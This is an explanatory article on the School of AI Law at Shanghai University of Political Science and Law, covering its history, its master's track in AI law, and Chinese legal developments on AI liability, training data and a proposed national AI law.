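# The School of AI Law at Shanghai University of Political Science and Law

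## What is the School of AI Law, who runs it and what does it teach?

The School of AI Law (人工智能法学院) is a teaching and research unit of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law (SHUPL, 上海政法学院), a public institution in the west of Shanghai. In September 2022 the school was recruiting students for an AI law track in a professional master's degree, and it still had its own name and staff in 2025.

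AI law means the legal rules that apply to AI systems and to those who build, supply and use them. It is easy to confuse with legal AI, which means AI tools for legal work, such as software that searches past cases or helps a judge draft a judgment. If a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, who pays is a question of AI law, while a program that finds earlier robot cases for the pedestrian's lawyer is legal AI. The pedestrian might bring a claim against the company that ran the robot under fault liability, which depends on showing that someone acted wrongly or carelessly. They might also bring a claim against the company that made the robot under product liability, which makes a producer or seller responsible for harm caused by a defective product.

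In their review of the field, *中国数字法学研究的奠基与深拓（2018-2023）*, 宋 and 赵 (2024) found that early Chinese research on "digital law" focused on smart courts, which use digital technology to handle cases. Research then widened to include privacy, online platforms, algorithms and cybercrime while China was drafting its Personal Information Protection Law and compiling its Civil Code. A school with "AI law" in its name could therefore teach the regulation of AI, lawyers' use of AI, or both.

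### The university

SHUPL dates from 1984. According to its brochure for master's applicants (上海政法学院, 2022), it was a training college for political and legal officials, then a junior college of law, then the law school of Shanghai University, a separate institution. It began to take master's students in 1998. In September 2004 the city government approved the creation of SHUPL from that law school, making it independent. In November 2014 control passed to the Shanghai Municipal Education Commission, which shares responsibility for SHUPL with the city's justice bureau.

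Law is still the dominant subject at Shanghai University of Political Science and Law (SHUPL, 上海政法学院). The university's 2026 budget statement, *上海市2026年市级单位预算*, describes law as its trunk, with politics, economics, management and the arts among the branches, and full-time undergraduate teaching as its main work. SHUPL had more than 260 international students from over 60 countries in June 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai University of Political Science and Law* (2025). It also hosts a national centre for judicial cooperation with the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, the security and economic bloc that includes China and Russia, which helps explain why Russian appears so often in its admissions rules.

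SHUPL's English name calls it a university, but its Chinese name, 上海政法学院, ends in 学院, which means "college" or "institute". Institutions with full university titles use 大学. SHUPL still gave 上海政法学院 as its full name in its 2026 spring admissions charter, *2026年上海市普通高校春季考试招生章程*, and the Shanghai news outlet 上观新闻 was still using it on 4 December in *以法理思辨回应人工智能时代课题，上海市高校大学生法治辩论赛总决赛举行* (2026).

The Chinese word for a dean, 院长, is also the word for the president of a college, which makes it harder to work out who runs the School of AI Law. In a news report, the 院长 of 上海政法学院 is the head of the whole university. In 2022 that was Liu Xiaohong (刘晓红), a professor who also led SHUPL's teaching team in international arbitration. Neither position would make her dean of the School of AI Law.

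### The school's age, leadership and name

The school existed by September 2022, when the university's brochure listed it fifth among the eleven units that took master's students, after the schools of law, criminal justice, economic law and international law, and just before the police school. It may have been founded well before then, since a school can teach undergraduates for years before it takes postgraduates. The exact founding date, any predecessor unit, and the names of the past and present deans remain unconfirmed.

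The school's Chinese name, 人工智能法学院, can be read as either a school (学院) of AI law (人工智能法) or a law school (法学院) of artificial intelligence (人工智能). Both English translations are therefore in use, "School of AI Law" and "Law School of Artificial Intelligence". The first fits the teaching better, since SHUPL labelled the school's master's track 人工智能法, "AI law".

One SHUPL academic gives a third English name, "School of Digital Intelligence and Law", as a primary affiliation and the "Law School of Artificial Intelligence" as another. SHUPL may have renamed the school or merged it into a larger unit, or the academic may belong to two separate units.

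In its recruitment plan for 2025, SHUPL (上海政法学院) advertised a post at the School of AI Law under the old name, 人工智能法学院, with the same telephone number it had given master's applicants in 2022. The plan gave two other schools a second title in brackets, listing the school of international law as also a school of international arbitration and the police school as also a school of forensic science, but it gave the School of AI Law none. If "Digital Intelligence and Law" is a new name for the school, SHUPL probably adopted it after drawing up the plan. It could equally be a separate unit that had no vacancy to advertise. "School of AI Law" is the safer name until SHUPL's own usage settles the matter.

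The size of the staff is also unconfirmed. The school's 2025 vacancy was for one full-time teacher in big data or a related field, preferably with practical experience and a period of study abroad. It was one of fifteen posts across the university. The law school's vacancy in the same plan required a doctorate in law, but this one did not, so a data specialist with no legal training could have applied. One post does not show how much computing the students learn, but it suggests that the school wanted technical knowledge on its own staff and did not mean to rely entirely on lawyers.

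### The master's track in AI law

For entry in 2023, the school offered one specialism, AI law, within the Juris Master, China's professional master's degree in law. According to the university, the degree had ten tracks, and the others included government legal work, corporate compliance, sports law and "smart policing". The school had no academic master's degree of its own that year, which would have led more naturally to a doctorate and a research career.

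Law graduates could apply for a two-year course at 25,000 yuan a year, and graduates in other subjects for a three-year course at 23,000 yuan a year, making the full fees 50,000 and 69,000 yuan. SHUPL planned to admit 22 law graduates and 18 other graduates across all ten tracks. It did not publish a separate figure for AI law, but an even division of the 40 places would have given the track four students. SHUPL warned applicants that its whole plan, for about 354 master's students across the university, depended on a quota that the education ministry had not yet issued.

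Applicants sat four written papers: political theory, English or Russian, and two national law papers, one on foundations and one more comprehensive. None tested mathematics or programming, and a computer scientist who wanted to study AI law had to learn enough law to pass.

The teaching leaned the same way, at least as SHUPL described it to applicants. All Juris Master students took the education ministry's compulsory courses. SHUPL added practical training, with classes in legal writing, negotiation, evidence, legal English and the analysis of administrative, criminal and civil cases. It also listed logic, basic accounting and the technical examination of physical evidence. None of the courses it named was in machine learning, data science or programming. The AI law track may have included some computing, since each track had more specialised content and the schools recommended electives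 to suit students' career plans. SHUPL did not name the courses specific to the AI law track.

Much would then have depended on students' previous education. SHUPL said that it tried to connect non-law graduates' earlier subjects with their legal studies, which in this track would favour computing graduates. Law graduates got supplementary teaching in politics, economics and management. SHUPL also planned to give each student two supervisors, an academic for scholarship and an outside practitioner for professional work. An engineer or a technology company's lawyer could be very useful in the second role, but it is unconfirmed whether the school appointed any.

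This brochure may not reflect what the school teaches now. SHUPL published it two months before the release of ChatGPT, and many law schools have rethought their courses since.

Other schools at SHUPL also taught parts of the subject, so a student interested in data or algorithms might never have enrolled in the School of AI Law. In the same admissions round, the school of economic law offered information law and intellectual property as research directions within an academic master's degree that had 14 places, and the police school ran the track in smart policing.

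Whether the school has its own bachelor's degree is unconfirmed. The university's spring 2026 admissions charter listed 20 places in a law class for work involving foreign countries and 20 in Russian, but no program specifically on AI. Spring admission is only a secondary route into Shanghai's universities, so the charter is weak evidence of what the main intake offers.

Beijing Institute of Technology's undergraduate programme in law and AI includes far more computing than SHUPL's published account of its Juris Master describes. The plan for the AI component, *人工智能辅修专业（无学位）培养方案* (2024), consists of nine courses worth 26 credits. Students begin with programming in C in their second semester, go on to data structures and algorithms, databases, operating systems and machine learning, and reach deep learning and big data processing in their sixth. Someone who completes all this can build a simple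 model as well as argue about one. The Juris Master is a short professional degree, however, and no two-year law degree could fit in so much.

宋 and 赵 regarded this as a general weakness of Chinese digital law research, in which interdisciplinary work had not yet absorbed the language of the fields it borrowed from. Students who take an AI law degree without much computing may end up with the same weakness. The argument for such a degree is that a lawyer who has to prove fault or a product defect can call an expert witness and mainly needs to know what to ask. How well this works depends on how much of the answer the lawyer understands.

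### Chongqing, Beijing and the claim to be first

Southwest University of Political Science and Law, in Chongqing, has a School of AI Law with the same Chinese name as SHUPL's, 人工智能法学院. The two universities' names are also similar, so it is easy to credit one school with the other's work.

The journalist 赵 (2026) reported in *92家高校及科研院所联合成立高校人工智能法律实训联盟* that 92 universities and research institutes formed an alliance in Guangzhou to train law students with AI. Three teachers gave model lessons in criminal, civil and administrative law on a commercial training platform, and the civil law teacher came from the institute of legal technology at Southwest, the Chongqing school. A former president of the Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court told the meeting that legal practitioners must now be able to operate AI tools, check their output, innovate with them and guard against their risks. This is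 training in how to use AI for legal work, which any law degree could include, whereas SHUPL's track, judging by its title, concerns AI law. The contrast may partly reflect what each university publicised, since a school can teach both. It is also unclear whether SHUPL joined the alliance, because 赵 named only eleven of the 92 members and SHUPL was not among them.

The closer parallel to SHUPL's master's track is in Beijing, at the Communication University of China, which trains many of the country's broadcasters. It will admit its first Juris Master students in "AI governance" in 2027. 刘 (2026) reported in *中国传媒大学首设人工智能治理方向法律硕士，首批计划招生10人* that the university had set aside ten places for them. SHUPL did not promise its AI law track a fixed number of places in the 2023 round. The Beijing track also has a narrower focus on the media, covering the labelling of synthetic content, recommendation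 algorithms, copyright in AI-generated work and false information. More than ten teachers in the school responsible already study AI law and policy, according to the head of its law department, and the university intends to add colleagues from journalism and computer science. As at SHUPL, a solid grounding in law comes first. The department head also asked for an interest in the technology, but not a qualification in it.

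There is no basis for calling SHUPL's school the first of its kind in China, because neither its founding date nor that of the Chongqing school is confirmed. The dates of the master's tracks are clearer. 刘's headline describes the Communication University as "first establishing" (首设) its AI governance track. This probably means a first for that university rather than for China, because SHUPL was inviting applications for a Juris Master track in AI law four admission years earlier.

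## What has the school contributed to AI law research and to Chinese legislation?

The School of AI Law has no confirmed part in drafting any Chinese AI law, regulation or court guidance. Its research record is also unconfirmed, including whether its staff have published on AI regulation, liability or governance. Academics elsewhere in China have written model laws, helped with local regulations and publicly lobbied for a national AI law.

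### Research by the school's staff

The school's name is part of the difficulty. A search under one of its English names would miss work published under the others, and a search under the Chinese name would also bring up papers from the Chongqing school.

Some journals do not print an author's school. In *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), eight scholars debated the case for an AI law, and the journal listed each author's institution, city and postcode but no school or department. That format would not distinguish a teacher at the School of AI Law from one at SHUPL's law school or police school. A reader would need a fuller byline or a list of the school's staff to credit such a paper to the School of AI Law.

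One assistant professor lists the school as an affiliation, but that does not show what the school as a whole works on. The school has its own master's track, so it has probably published something on its subject. But until particular papers can be matched to its staff, no one can fairly describe the school's position on who should pay when AI causes harm, or compare it with the rules that Chinese courts now apply.

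Influence on legislation should be easier to trace, because drafters often sign their work. Being listed as a drafter is strong evidence that an academic helped write a text. A written comment to officials is weaker evidence, but it shows what the academic asked for. Attending a conference shows little more than interest, though a speech there shows the academic's public position.

### The 2024 scholars' draft

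In March 2024 seven experts published a complete AI law of their own, a "scholars' draft" with no official force. The English translation, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University in Washington. It names all seven drafters:

- Zhang Linghan, China University of Political Science and Law
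- Yang Jianjun, Northwest University of Political Science and Law
- Cheng Ying, China Academy of Information and Communications Technology
- Zhao Jingwu, Beihang University
- Han Xuzhi, East China University of Political Science and Law
- Zheng Zhifeng, Southwest University of Political Science and Law
- Xu Xiaoben, Zhongnan University of Economics and Law

None of them is from SHUPL, but two of the affiliations could be confused with it. East China University of Political Science and Law is also in Shanghai, and its digital law institute released the draft on its WeChat account. Southwest University of Political Science and Law, in Chongqing, has its own School of AI Law (人工智能法学院).

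Six of the seven drafters also contributed to the journal debate, along with one scholar from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and another from Beihang. Again, no one from SHUPL took part. The journal's editors wrote that most academics now favoured pressing ahead with an AI law, though they disagreed about its aims, structure and detailed rules. The overlap between the drafters and the journal's contributors suggests that a fairly small circle led this work in 2024. SHUPL staff may have commented on the draft informally, but there is no confirmed evidence of it.

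Article 7 requires developers, providers and users of AI to take the technical and management measures needed for safety, and to bear the "corresponding legal liabilities" for what they do. That wording does not settle whether an injured person must prove fault. According to the translation's introduction, the draft also specifies situations in which developers, providers or users are liable for the misuse of AI tools.

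Other duties would matter in a lawsuit. Article 9 requires developers and providers to assess and explain safety risks and to set up human supervision. Article 33 requires providers to tell users about a product's limitations and potential risks. If a company knew that its system failed in heavy rain and didn't tell users, a claimant could point to a specific duty the company had broken, which is usually easier than arguing that it was careless.

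Article 26 encourages developers and providers to buy insurance, including cover for harm to third parties. But it does not require them to, so someone injured by a small company's product could win in court and still receive no compensation.

The rule on training data, Article 24, is more exact. A developer may train a model on copyrighted material without permission or payment if the use differs from the material's original purpose or function, does not affect the material's normal use, and does not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. The developer must also mark the source conspicuously.

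If a company trained a grammar checker on a publisher's crime novels, it would probably owe nothing beyond the acknowledgement, because the grammar checker would not replace the novels and the publisher could go on selling them. If the company instead used the novels to build a service that wrote cheap crime fiction in the same style, the publisher could argue that the service harmed its sales, and the third condition would be in doubt.

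Authors can object to this rule because each of them may lose too little to prove unreasonable harm, even if the developer gains a great deal from their combined work. Developers can also object, since it is hard to see how they could conspicuously mark every source when a model is trained on millions of documents.

Article 30 of the draft is closest to the school's interests because it would have the state promote AI-related academic disciplines and training. The university might benefit from this, but that does not mean it helped write the draft. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the draft as not enacted.

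### Shanghai's regulations and the Shanghai Law Society

Local lawmaking looks like a more natural route for a Shanghai school. The standing committee of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress adopted the *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Sector* on 22 September 2022. They are mainly meant to promote the industry. Article 1 lists aims such as stronger innovation, wider use of AI in the economy and city government, and a world-class cluster of AI companies.

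The School of AI Law already existed when the regulations passed, but that does not place any of its staff in the drafting.

The Shanghai Law Society, an association of the city's legal scholars and practitioners, did have a role in drafting. In July 2024 its vice president, Shi Weidong, told visiting academics about its experience of preparing an "expert proposal draft" of Shanghai's data regulations, the AI industry regulations and local standards for data trading. Southeast University Law School's *Professor Wang Lusheng and His team from Southeast University's Digital Law Team* (2024) describes the meeting, but credits the work to the society as a whole and does not name the drafters.

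SHUPL academics could have taken part through the society, as could academics from any other law school in the city. It is also unclear how much of the society's text lawmakers kept. Crediting the School of AI Law with any of this work would require a list of the drafting group's members or a statement from one of them.

At the same meeting, Wang Lusheng of Southeast University in Nanjing proposed that the law societies of the Yangtze River Delta, the region around Shanghai, lead universities there in designing a shared training programme in digital law. Shi supported the idea. SHUPL would be an obvious candidate, but there is no confirmation that the programme went ahead or that SHUPL joined it.

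In the same week, on 6 July 2024, some of SHUPL's international students were in the audience at the Rule of Law Forum of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which was about the law and ethics of humanoid robots. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Intl students bridge law, AI in Shanghai* (2024), they heard experts discuss open-source robotics and intellectual property in AI-generated products, and had lively discussions of their own. The photograph of the visit came from SHUPL's School of International Communication and Exchange. None of this connects the School of AI Law with the forum's programme or with legislation.

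Cui's *Blue Book on AI and Rule of Law in the World (2022)* collects material on AI's risks to privacy, data security and equal treatment, and on how law might respond. The translator of the English edition reportedly worked in SHUPL's School of Economic Law, not its School of AI Law. The translation makes the survey available to more readers, but it is not evidence of original research by the translator.

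### The Supreme People's Court Opinions

On 7 September 2026 China's highest court issued 24 articles of guidance on disputes involving AI. The guidance interprets existing statutes, such as the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law, because China has no dedicated AI law.

Scholars helped with the Supreme People's Court's opinions on AI disputes, but the court has thanked them only as a group. Its launch statement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (Supreme People's Court, 2026), acknowledged support from central government bodies, the AI industry and academic experts. According to *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* in the court's newspaper (人民法院报, 2026), the court set up a drafting group in 2025. The group studied questions that judges often asked, cases in the court's database and foreign law, and then heard from local courts, companies, scholars and government departments. The court's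 adjudication committee reviewed the resulting draft line by line and had the drafters add protection for the names and images of dead people.

Someone from the School of AI Law could have been among those scholars, but so could someone from almost any Chinese law school. The academics who later explained the Opinions to the public are a poor guide to who was consulted. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University, for example, said in a television interview that the biggest argument during drafting was over whether new rules would hold back the industry. He may have seen some of that argument himself, but the interview does not establish that he was consulted.

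Under the Opinions, fault liability applies unless a statute provides otherwise. Sun Haoliang (2026), in *规则转译*, listed the factors that judges should weigh: how someone used the system, how autonomous and transparent it was, how much harm it could do, and whether anyone could technically have prevented that harm. Sun, a vice president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, saw this as a way to stop judges from imposing liability without fault too readily and so discouraging innovation.

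AI products in physical form, such as self-driving cars, come under product liability instead. Sun wrote that judges deciding whether a product is defective should consider its purpose, how far it learns by itself and how much control the user has.

The two approaches can work together in a single road accident. For example, a driver using a car's driver-assistance system might be looking down at a phone when a defect stops the system from braking, and the car hits a pedestrian, whose losses come to 100,000 yuan. The Internet Info Agency's *Supreme Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI* (2026) reported that the Opinions specifically address harm caused jointly by a vehicle defect and a driver's fault. Shen explained in 陈周滢 (2026), *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！*, that each party pays according to its share of responsibility, or equally if the court cannot determine those shares.

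If the court put 60 per cent of the responsibility on the manufacturer and 40 per cent on the driver, the manufacturer would pay 60,000 yuan and the driver 40,000. If it could not tell the two causes apart, each would pay 50,000. The car's seller could also be liable, which would change the division.

If a chatbot wrongly tells people that the pedestrian was drunk, the Opinions treat the harm to the pedestrian's reputation much as Chinese law treats defamatory posts on an online platform. According to the court newspaper's summary, 人民法院报 (2026), *以人为本智能向善*, the chatbot's provider is liable if the pedestrian notifies it and it fails to take prompt steps to stop the false statements. A provider that acts quickly would have a good defence, even though its own product produced the false statements.

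Sun argues for treating the car and the chatbot differently because generative AI mainly produces information and does not directly injure anyone. This reasoning works well enough for a false story about a pedestrian, but it is less convincing when a chatbot tells a patient the wrong dose of a medicine, because the patient's injury is physical even though the chatbot produced only text. A fault rule also requires the patient to show what the developer did wrong inside a system that the patient cannot inspect.

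The adjudication committee seems to have felt some of this tension. It told judges to protect users and restrain companies' urge for profit, while Shen welcomed the fault rule because companies that had done nothing wrong would not have to pay.

On training data, the Opinions settle much less than the scholars' draft. They generally let a developer train on personal information that is already lawfully public, within a reasonable scope, unless the person has expressly refused. The developer needs consent if the use would seriously affect that person's rights. The Opinions leave open whether training on copyrighted works infringes copyright, as MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026) pointed out. Article 24 of the scholars' draft would give the publisher of the crime novels a clear answer, but the court has not yet given one. The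 Opinions' drafters told the committee that they would first guide lower courts on the unsettled questions through reference cases and written answers, and issue firmer rules once they had more experience.

### A national AI law

China's legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Nobody has had an official text to comment on, so the absence of a known submission from the School of AI Law means very little.

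Academics have also proposed AI laws of their own. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led the drafting of a rival model law, which would create a dedicated AI regulator and require licences for high-risk activities. Legal 500 attributes a second proposal, apparently the 2024 scholars' draft, to scholars at China University of Political Science and Law, although its seven drafters came from seven institutions. Joint work is often credited to its best-known participant, so a minor contribution by SHUPL to some other project could have gone unnoticed.

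Shi Jianzhong, a vice president of China University of Political Science and Law and a senior government adviser, argued in a speech in Shanghai for a law that would promote AI as well as regulate it, according to MLex's *Chinese legal scholar calls for AI Law to boost development* (2024). MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025) covered an article he wrote on the subject the next year for Legal Daily, the Communist Party's official legal newspaper. His advisory post gives him access to officials that most law teachers lack, but neither the speech nor the article is evidence that he changed anyone's mind.

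The campaign was still going in the autumn of 2026. On 20 September Li Shuguang, dean of Tianjin University's law school, called for faster work on a basic AI law, according to 陈彬 (2026), *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题*. He argued that AI had become a system that could act in the real world, and that the law needed ways to identify AI agents and to authorise, record and control what they do. Whether the dean of SHUPL's School of AI Law has made a similar appeal is unconfirmed, and difficult to check without the dean's name.
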